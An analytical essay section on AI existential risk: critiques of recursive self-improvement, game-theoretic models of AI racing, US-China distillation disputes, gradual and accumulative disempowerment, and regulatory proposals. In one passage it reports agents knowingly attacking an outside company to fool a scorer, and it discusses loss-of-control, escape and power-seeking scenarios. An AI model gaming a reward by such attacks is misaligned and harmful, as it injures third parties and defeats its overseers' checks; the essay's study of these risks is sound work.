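The most detailed empirical case against the loop, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), predates these measurements. El Louadi examined an argument that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines and so start an intelligence explosion. Bostrom later added that the resulting superintelligence might be misaligned and lethal. El Louadi concluded at the end of November 2025 that nobody had observed any of these steps.

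He was right that no system had improved itself continuously without people, and none has in the year since. He also argued that people had devised every major new architecture from 2023 to 2025. Anthropic hardly disputes this, but replies that such ideas are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at this work. If Anthropic is right, AI can speed up development a great deal without inventing anything as important as the Transformer, the architecture that all current frontier models use.

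Later evidence weighs against El Louadi's claim that progress showed no sign of acceleration. METR's central estimate is that the pace of progress has doubled at Anthropic, although its lowest estimate, a factor of 1.1, would be barely noticeable. El Louadi's graph also could not have shown an acceleration caused by AI, because he calculated its main line, which he calls the "observed loss trajectory", from the growth in computing and a known relationship between computing and performance. The line would have looked the same if AI had made the research itself more productive.

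To show diminishing returns, he compared spending with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while annual gains on the test fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. His point about rising spending is stronger, and Tadepalli's analysis supports it. If companies have to keep buying much more computing power to maintain the acceleration, the loop is less self-sustaining than the halving example suggests.

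We can infer little about a future superintelligence from the absence of lethal misalignment so far. If "lethal misalignment" means misalignment that kills everyone, nobody could publish a paper reporting it. Weaker forms have appeared. For example, OpenAI's agents knowingly attacked an outside company to fool a scorer.

Other sceptics distrust the people making the forecasts. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Scientific American noted that Anthropic had proposed the option of a pause days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Talk of self-improving AI can make a company look both valuable and responsible. METR's assessment partly addresses this objection, because outsiders examined internal data and reached their own estimate. But it can't fully address the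 objection while Anthropic decides which evidence the public may see.

Newport makes a more fundamental objection, that companies can't count on language models to supply the innovations a superintelligence would need. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as an idea that Silicon Valley futurists have promoted since the 1960s, but an idea's age doesn't count against it, and METR published its measurements two months after his essay. Still, the measurements don't refute him. They show that language models help people improve language models at well-defined tasks, whereas he doubts that better language models would ever amount to a superintelligence.

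The evidence on research judgement bears most directly on Newport's argument, because models would need that judgement to produce the missing innovations if people didn't. Their judgement has improved, but they still rarely make a better choice than a good researcher. Newport could therefore be right about superintelligence even if AI keeps speeding up the companies' work. He also thinks the belief in superintelligence does harm whether or not it is true, because people who think they are racing to build the most powerful technology ever will care less about the damage they do on the way. He considers the reckless tests that led to the Hugging Face attack an example.

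## Why companies and states keep racing

Newport worries that people in a race will take less care. This can happen without anyone being reckless, because competition can make a dangerous pace the sensible choice for each developer, even if all of them would prefer a slower one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked this out mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, two years before OpenAI was founded.

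### Trading safety for speed

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus safety is highest finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is low, reducing safety helps a team more than capability does. Enmity, e, is how much each team minds losing to a rival. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

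Suppose two completely hostile teams start with full precautions, µ is 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. By giving up one percentage point of safety, a team raises its chance of winning from 50% to 51%. It also accepts a 1% risk of disaster if it wins, which it does about half the time. The gain is about twice the expected loss, so the team makes the cut. The other team does the same, and both continue until their safety level, s, falls to 50%. Winning then leads to disaster half the time, so it is worth half as much, and further cuts no longer benefit either team.

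For n teams, the resulting risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ = 1, the formula gives:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (e = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| Half enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, but they do show how hostility and extra competitors can each make a race more dangerous.

More surprisingly, knowing about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. With two fully hostile teams, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and it is also 67% if both teams know both capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.5 allows 50% safety, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 10%. AI companies can test one another's released models, so they are probably closer to this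 case than to knowing nothing about capabilities. But teams in the model can't inspect one another's precautions, and being able to do so might make them more willing to be careful.

### Two developers

Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster be worse than losing to a hated rival. The following example does, and its numbers are purely illustrative. Two developers each choose to be careful or fast. The risk of an existential catastrophe is 2% if both are careful, 10% if one is fast and 20% if both are. If they avoid catastrophe, they share a prize of 100. They split it evenly if they made the same choice, and 90 to 10 in favour of a lone fast developer. If a catastrophe counts as zero, each developer can expect:

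| Its own choice | If its rival is careful | If its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 49 | 9 |
| Fast | 81 | 40 |

The 81, for example, is the expected value of a 90% chance of getting 90. Each developer does better by being fast, whatever its rival does, because 81 is more than 49 and 40 is more than 9. But if both developers follow this reasoning, each gets 40 instead of 49, and the risk of catastrophe is ten times as high. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

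A developer that counts catastrophe as zero treats human extinction as no worse than earning nothing. Suppose it instead counts catastrophe as a loss of L. Against a careful rival, speed gains it 32 and adds 8 percentage points of risk, so speed is the worse choice once L exceeds 400. Against a fast rival, speed gains it 31 and adds 10 points, so the threshold is 310. A developer that puts L above 400, four times the whole prize, therefore does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

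Most people would surely consider the death of everyone, including themselves, more than four times as bad as losing a market. They might still race if they thought extinction was unlikely. If all the risks in the example were a tenth as high, L would have to exceed 4,900 before being careful was the better choice in every case. Two developers could therefore agree about how bad extinction would be and still make opposite choices. A company's incentives can also differ from those of its staff, because its shareholders can't lose more than they invested.

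The threshold for L also depends on the value of being ahead. If a lone fast developer got 60 instead of 90, the threshold would fall from 400 to about 63. If it got only 54, being careful would be the better choice even if catastrophe counted as no loss at all.

One developer with a low L is enough to create much of the danger. The risk is 2% if both developers are careful, 10% if one is fast, and 20% if both are fast. A developer that stays careful while its rival is fast therefore halves the risk, which weakens the common argument that restraint is pointless because somebody else will build the technology anyway.

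Companies know that they have this problem. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites OpenAI's Charter, in which the company warns of a late-stage race "without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI also promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. AGI is AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of intellectual work. Under this promise, OpenAI itself decides which projects qualify.

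Felstead adds that competitors who agree to pause development might appear to be restricting output, which antitrust law can forbid. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution could deter them. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators to clarify which kinds of safety coordination were legal.

### The case for racing

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. People who defend racing mostly point to China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum break their case into four assumptions:

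1. Developers can build AGI, or something similarly powerful, soon.
2. Whoever controls it while competitors don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Other countries are already racing, or probably will.

If all four are true, a country that slows down alone may hand control of the world to a careless or authoritarian rival. Anthropic has warned that authoritarian governments could set the rules for AI and use the best models for automated repression, and it argues that democracies must lead. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that if every company in a democratic country slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw no way to persuade them to stop, because nobody could enforce an agreement. According to Semafor, he wanted democracies to move fast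 enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September, he was calling for a slower pace.

To include the fear of a hostile winner in the example, suppose a developer also loses D if a lone fast rival wins. A developer that is careful against a fast rival then accepts a 90% chance of losing D to lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 points. Care is the better choice only if L is greater than 310 plus nine times D. So a developer that considers a rival's victory half as bad as extinction does better to race against a rival that is certain to be fast, however large L is. The example already includes the danger of racing, so pointing out that danger doesn't answer this argument.

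### The case against

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. That may require a lead of many capability levels, not just one, and rivals can keep the lead small by sabotaging or bombing data centres or by stealing a model's weights. In 2025, most observers put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only level 5 can stop a well-resourced state's highest-priority operations. An intelligence explosion might produce a large lead anyway, but it would also make losing control of the AI more likely. If that happened, no country would have the advantage.

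Racing also creates dangers that alignment can't remove. A country that expected an opponent to dominate it might start a war while it still could. AI might help one country find another's nuclear submarines, or appear to. The other country would then fear losing its ability to retaliate and might keep its weapons ready to launch at very short notice. A race leaves governments less time to negotiate over such dangers.

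The most important part of the reply is that a rival's choice isn't fixed. A country that races gives its opponents a reason to race too, so acting on the belief that they will race can make it true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain its opponent would race regardless, but they think no country can be certain of this.

They show how these arguments change the game in a series of payoff tables. The series begins with a prisoner's dilemma and ends with a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is best for both sides but holding back alone is worst. The example also becomes a stag hunt if L is 500 and D is 100:

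| Its own choice | If its rival is careful | If its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 39 | −131 |
| Fast | 31 | −60 |

Each developer now wants to be careful if the other is. But a developer that is careful while its rival races loses so much that it needs to be about 90% sure of the rival's restraint before taking that risk. So two developers that would both prefer caution could keep racing just because each suspects the other will.

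How much verification would help depends on which game they are playing. In the stag hunt, reliable proof that a rival is holding back would be enough for a developer to hold back too. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a developer with such proof would still gain 32 by being fast, so an agreement would also need a penalty larger than 32. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want both verification and enforcement, but they don't estimate how likely countries are to achieve them. This is a serious gap because their high ranking of mutual restraint depends partly on cooperation being feasible.

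### China and the distillation of American models

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think an AGI race had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models' weights. The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". But jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are coming to believe in AGI without yet believing in superintelligence. If so, they have less reason to think that whoever builds AGI first will dominate everyone else.

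Much of the dispute between the United States and China is about distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told US senators that this was not inherently nefarious, since Google uses it to make its faster Gemini Flash models from larger ones. According to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and used these to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

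In September, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of breaching American companies' terms of use by distilling their models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). According to Fox News, Anthropic had alleged that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. China's commerce ministry replied that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It threatened countermeasures if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

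Nobody has established how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and developers who use it still need advanced computing power.

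If the US official is right, distillation weakens the argument that China would keep going if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers might catch up, but they would then have fewer new American advances to learn from. If the other two people are right, China can more easily continue alone. American officials can't consistently argue both that Chinese progress depends on American models and that China would progress just as fast without them.

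Distillation also makes a lead less valuable, which should reduce the reward for racing. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions, so a company that is only slightly ahead and expects rivals to copy its releases might hurry more. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If so, a careful company's progress could make less careful developers more dangerous.

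The US government wants to preserve American companies' lead in AI. In November, it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

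A large lead over China could give American companies time to be careful, but only if they used it that way. Each company's closest competitor may be another American company, and a lead over China would not reduce that competition. The restrictions could also increase hostility between the United States and China. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the restrictions would test the countries' fragile détente.

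### Shared worries and limited agreements

Chinese officials take some of the dangers seriously. In September, the minister of state security listed six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime, but Beijing rejected American calls to slow down (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Someone with that view would rate the risks lower and so have less reason to slow down.

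That view may be changing. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the journal didn't call for slower development, and some readers may see the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

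The way Americans describe the race can also make restraint harder to negotiate. In his September essay, Amodei described it as a contest between democratic and authoritarian regimes, and China's foreign ministry issued a sharp rebuke (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). Lim thinks China wants an equal say in setting standards. China is unlikely to accept a slowdown that it believes would preserve an American lead.

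The U.S. and Chinese governments have nevertheless begun to talk about AI. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), they held their first AI dialogue in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At a summit in Washington that month, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After meeting Xi Jinping again in November, Trump said they would "do some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

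These agreements could stop an accident or a misunderstanding from becoming a war, and they might build some trust. But Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and neither that agreement nor the incident channel limits how fast either country develops AI.

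## How human control could be lost without any single dangerous model

Competition pushes companies and governments to use AI as well as build it, because those that hand more work to AI may outperform those that keep people in charge. Some researchers think humanity could lose control this way even if no model ever tried to take over. Today's harmless models would then be part of the same process as later ones, which makes direct risk harder to separate from trajectory risk.

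### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe has one cause, usually a misaligned superintelligence. Kasirzadeh's example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computers, which make it better at acquiring factories and power stations. Its influence spreads quickly because so much of the economy is connected, and each gain makes the machine harder to stop.

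An accumulative catastrophe starts with many AI systems, none of which could end civilisation on its own. Each disrupts some part of society, such as the job market or the news. The disruptions spread, make one another worse and wear down society's ability to recover. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh imagines this happening in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust makes it harder to restore order, governments are too busy with domestic problems to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

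Accumulated damage can make an otherwise survivable disaster unrecoverable. Suppose a society has 100 units of capacity to cope with trouble and can't recover if that capacity falls below 50. A cyberattack that removes 30 units leaves it with 70, so it recovers. But if earlier generations of models had caused ten disruptions that each permanently removed three units, the same attack would leave it with only 40. Under the cumulative-risk formula, this catastrophe would count against the generation of models that carried out the attack, even though earlier generations had made it possible.

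The weakest part of the scenario is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, pointing to Covid-19, when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not to expect it to be permanent, and the world economy recovered from Covid-19.

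### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control that involves no collapse and might even look like prosperity. Their argument has five main steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because they can't function without human work and cooperation.
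2. AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes this dependence. It also weakens deliberate control, since workers whom nobody needs can't achieve much by going on strike.
3. Organisations that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't, so even reluctant ones follow.
4. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to keep influence in the others. Companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to lobby governments and shape public opinion.
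5. Eventually people can't command resources or affect important decisions, and have no way to regain that power.

People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies make what people want. Consumer spending is about 70% of US economic output, and pay for labour is about 60%. If wages disappear, most people lose their influence over what companies produce. Early signs could be misleading, because in one simplified model wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

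Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruined its believers usually lost ground, because their communities lost out to others. If AI systems can create and spread ideas by themselves, a harmful ideology could survive without healthy human followers.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which limits even a dictator's power.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of a growing economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

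*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how humans could lose control of an institution without anyone intending it. Once AI systems can allocate resources quickly, human deliberation starts to look like an expensive delay. The institution cuts it to save money, and people then have no effective way to challenge its decisions.

### A state that lives on AI profits

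Suppose a state collects 100 a year in taxes, 70 from wages and 30 from company profits. A health programme would cost 5 a year and raise wages, and therefore wage taxes, by 10%. It would bring in 7 a year in extra tax, so even a government that cared nothing for its citizens would have a reason to pay for it.

Now suppose AI has taken over most of the work, so that taxes on wages bring in 10 and taxes on profits bring in 150. The state's revenue is 60% higher, but the same programme would bring in only 1 and still cost 5. A month-long general strike would cost the state about 0.5% of its annual revenue in wage taxes alone, down from nearly 6% before.

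The state could easily afford the programme, and voters could still demand it. The state might also pay everyone a generous income from taxes on AI profits. That would prevent poverty, but people would depend for their income on a state that hardly depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because protecting people from the economy would depend entirely on the state continuing to act in their interest.

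Other changes could make it harder for citizens to control their government. If AI companies supplied most of the state's revenue, they would have more influence over its policies. If AI replaced much of the police and army, fewer people would be in a position to refuse an unlawful order. The state might also use AI to detect protests before they grew. Elections could continue, but a government that ignored the results would have much less to fear.

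Kulveit and colleagues' closest real example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so can be less responsive to its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments share much of their oil wealth with citizens but give them little say in politics. These two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes wages heavily. Oil wealth therefore shows that democracy would lose one of its supports if a state stopped needing its citizens' taxes, but not that it would have to fail.

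The loss of control would be permanent if people could not take back the responsibilities they had given to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch off an AI system but have no workable alternative to it. If AI ran the state's hospitals and payments, and nobody had trained for those jobs in decades, switching it off could kill many people. Maintaining backup systems and people's skills would make it much easier to take back control.

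### Why every model could pass its tests

The AI systems in this state could all be well aligned. One checks tax returns, another writes news stories and a third plans police patrols, and each does what its users ask without deceiving them or resisting correction. A developer that tested each model for sabotage or for help with weapons would find nothing wrong and could accurately rate the risk from each as low. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can drift away from human interests while every AI system follows its instructions. Better alignment could speed up this drift, because people delegate more to systems they trust.

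Researchers would have to study society as well as models to notice the problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major corporate decisions they make. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly places much of the work of managing this risk in society, after companies have deployed the models.

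But nobody knows what level of these measures would be dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes gradual disempowerment seriously but argues that even its military form needs a clear, formal definition. It also warns that people might not detect the decline until they had given up their authority. Without agreed thresholds, governments won't know when to act, and critics can't easily disprove the theory.

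### What present models contribute

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem. It searches 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Two of the four researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Some users relied on Claude to write all their romantic messages, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Others regretted sending messages it had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". In separate data from users who gave feedback, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who gave feedback could explain this. Users also rated these conversations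 more highly than average, so training a model on users' approval could make the problem worse.

These findings mostly concern potential harm to individuals, which is very different from humanity permanently losing its influence. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two. Teams of people and AI will probably outcompete people working alone before AI competes with people directly. If the people in those teams mostly pass on what the AI wrote, important work could stop reflecting human values while people still hold all the jobs.

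Current models can add to the risk of the path to stronger ones by replacing human skills and making people dependent on AI, a dependence that later models may deepen. This matters less if people can still reverse it.

Responsibility for this kind of harm is hard to divide. In the earlier example, preventing any one of the ten disruptions would have left society with 43 units after the attack, still below the 50 it needed, but preventing any four would have avoided the collapse. Each developer could truthfully say that its own system had made no difference, so no one would be held responsible if we asked only what would have happened without a particular model.

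Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total does serious damage. The comparison is useful, but a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while AI systems differ greatly in how much they reduce human control. Replacing police officers with a model could reduce it far more than using one to translate menus. A fair division of responsibility would consider what work each system took over and how hard it would be for people to take it back. It would also include the people who deployed the system, because developers decide what a model can do, but employers decide whom it replaces and governments decide whether an official can still overrule it.

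Courts can help when an AI agent causes a specific injury, but nobody can sue over a slow decline in everyone's influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for AI agents, accepts that protection against some kinds of disempowerment will have to come from politics.

### Whether people would let it happen

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress and a passive public, so each change reinforces the next and meets almost no resistance. But people have often resisted disruptive technology. English textile workers destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and writers' unions have already gone on strike to demand protection from AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States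 does and China's government controls AI more tightly. This makes a loss of control that is both global and permanent less likely.

Fear of powerful AI could itself change the outcome. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect a technological one. The idea of gradual disempowerment has already reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026).

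This criticism gives good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it doesn't rule out a decline with interruptions. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, but they warn that countries that limit AI may fall behind those that don't. Resistance may also work better early on, because a strike succeeds when an employer needs the strikers, and gradual disempowerment would remove that need. Jedlička accepts that these scenarios could unfold for a long time before any revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

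### Who would lose power in the end

*Gradual Disempowerment* also has to explain how the most powerful people would lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, finds no convincing explanation unless AI is misaligned. It argues that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of the danger, and would be few enough to agree on a response. A small group of people would then probably hold enormous power. Its rough guess is that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

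Readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* raised similar objections on the forum LessWrong, and one asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. The paper's defenders replied that companies and governments, rather than individuals, will develop and control most AI, and that even chief executives and prime ministers often serve institutions they can't freely direct. One defender imagined rival factions in a government fighting over an AI system's instructions until the system promoted the growth of one power structure at everyone else's expense. But some people might still control that structure, so the example doesn't fully answer the objection.

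*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself offers a more complete explanation, in which AI systems are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. Companies compete by giving these systems more freedom, and people come to accept that the systems spend some resources on their own projects. *How to Count AIs* suggests that an owner might allow this out of self-interest, because letting an AI use some of a company's assets for its own goals could work like a salary.

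A small difference in growth could then have a large effect. Suppose AI systems direct 1% of all wealth for their own purposes, and that wealth grows by 10% a year while the wealth that people direct grows by 5%. After about 99 years, AI systems would direct half of the total, even though people would be about 125 times as rich as before. Owners could therefore lose relative power without ever becoming poorer. People might also have decades to notice and respond, perhaps with the help of better-aligned AI.

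Kulveit doubts that future AI will solve the problem. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, he argues that people keep passing the problem to another institution that faces the same pressures. By the time a superintelligent adviser exists, companies and governments that already depend less on people will have decided whom it serves. He accepts that gradual disempowerment matters most if no sudden loss of control happens first.

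The objection about owners and leaders is strong, but it is more about who ends up in control than how bad the outcome is. Permanent rule by a small group could still be an existential catastrophe.

In a comment on Kulveit's post about the paper, Matthew Barnett questioned whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad. The aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution, and most people don't regret that. But the power aristocrats lost went to other people, and their descendants could share in it as citizens. The comparison would be reassuring only if people had similar protection under AI, or if the AI systems that gained power used it for something worthwhile.

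## Which policies answer which question

Most measures do much more about one of the two risks than the other. For example, a test of a single model would not reveal a slow loss of human influence, and a limit on future training would not stop a criminal from misusing a model already on sale.

| Measure | Effect on direct risk | Effect on trajectory risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Can keep a dangerous model from the public | Small if the company still uses the model for research |
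| Filters and monitoring of users | Make misuse harder | Small |
| Incident reports | Help developers to repair or withdraw a model | Warn of faults that its successors may share |
| Oversight of training and internal use | Can catch a dangerous model before release | Shows how much of the next model AI is building |
| Limits on the level or pace of capability | None on models already in use | Fewer dangerous generations, or more time before each |
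| International agreements | Small, apart from help with incidents | Make it safer for each country to slow down |

### What rules about releases miss

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Amodei, whose company supported the law, groups it with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency legislation. These laws help outsiders notice a danger, but SB 53 gives California no power to block a model.

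The European Union's rules for general-purpose models are stricter. They presume that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order its withdrawal. But these duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and the law exempts earlier research and development.

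Some of the models that matter most on the path to stronger AI, such as Anthropic's Model 2, are never put on the market. California's SB 53 partly covers these models. It requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, but the company still decides whether to continue.

In June 2026, Amodei proposed going beyond transparency to regulation like that of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the others. The government could then block or reverse a release. This would do a lot to reduce direct risk, and two of the four tests are also relevant to the trajectory. But unlike a grounded aircraft, which does no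 harm, a model that fails its tests may still be used inside the company to write its successor's code. A strict release rule could even encourage this, because a company that can't sell its strongest model can still profit from using it for research.

### What to do with extra time

Proposals to slow the whole field go back at least to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking companies not to train any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes the worry behind the letter: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" No independent inspectors were in place to check compliance, and the leading companies carried on.

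Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models couldn't yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. He believes that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

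How much a delay reduces risk depends on how much researchers learn during it. In the earlier example, where the risk triples with each generation, the total over eight generations was about 30%. If developers wait an extra year before the sixth generation, and that year of research multiplies the risk of each later generation by 0.36, as *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes, the total falls to about 12%. A second year lowers it to about 5%. If researchers learned so little from the available models that the multiplier was 0.9, one extra year would leave the total at about 27%. These figures exclude the risk from the fifth generation during the wait.

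Amodei's argument is convincing about alignment research but weaker about government. Legislators could have trained inspectors and decided who could order a company to stop without waiting for capable models. If they had started in 2023, the slowdown he wants now might be much easier to enforce.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a more ambitious statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. This would sacrifice far fewer benefits than a ban on all frontier training, because people could keep today's models and continue to build specialised ones. But it is harder to say when the ban would apply. To stop superintelligence before it is built, inspectors would need an earlier sign, such as a model that could do most AI research unaided,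 and the statement doesn't specify one.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan of September 2026 is for what he calls pacing, which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. It has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess training processes as well as finished models.
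2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Embedded evaluators would be there all the time, so they need no trigger and could fill much of the gap that rules about releases leave. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone and has since begun it. However, the evaluators' job is to check and report, which doesn't stop a training run. The public may also learn little from their reports, as when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

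Agreed limits on the rate of progress would act directly on the trajectory, but enforcing them would require measuring that rate. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. If the limit had been two times, the same evidence could have been used to argue either that Anthropic had broken it or that it had complied. An early limit would therefore have to allow for a wide margin of error or be based on something easier to measure, such as the computing power a company devotes to capability research.

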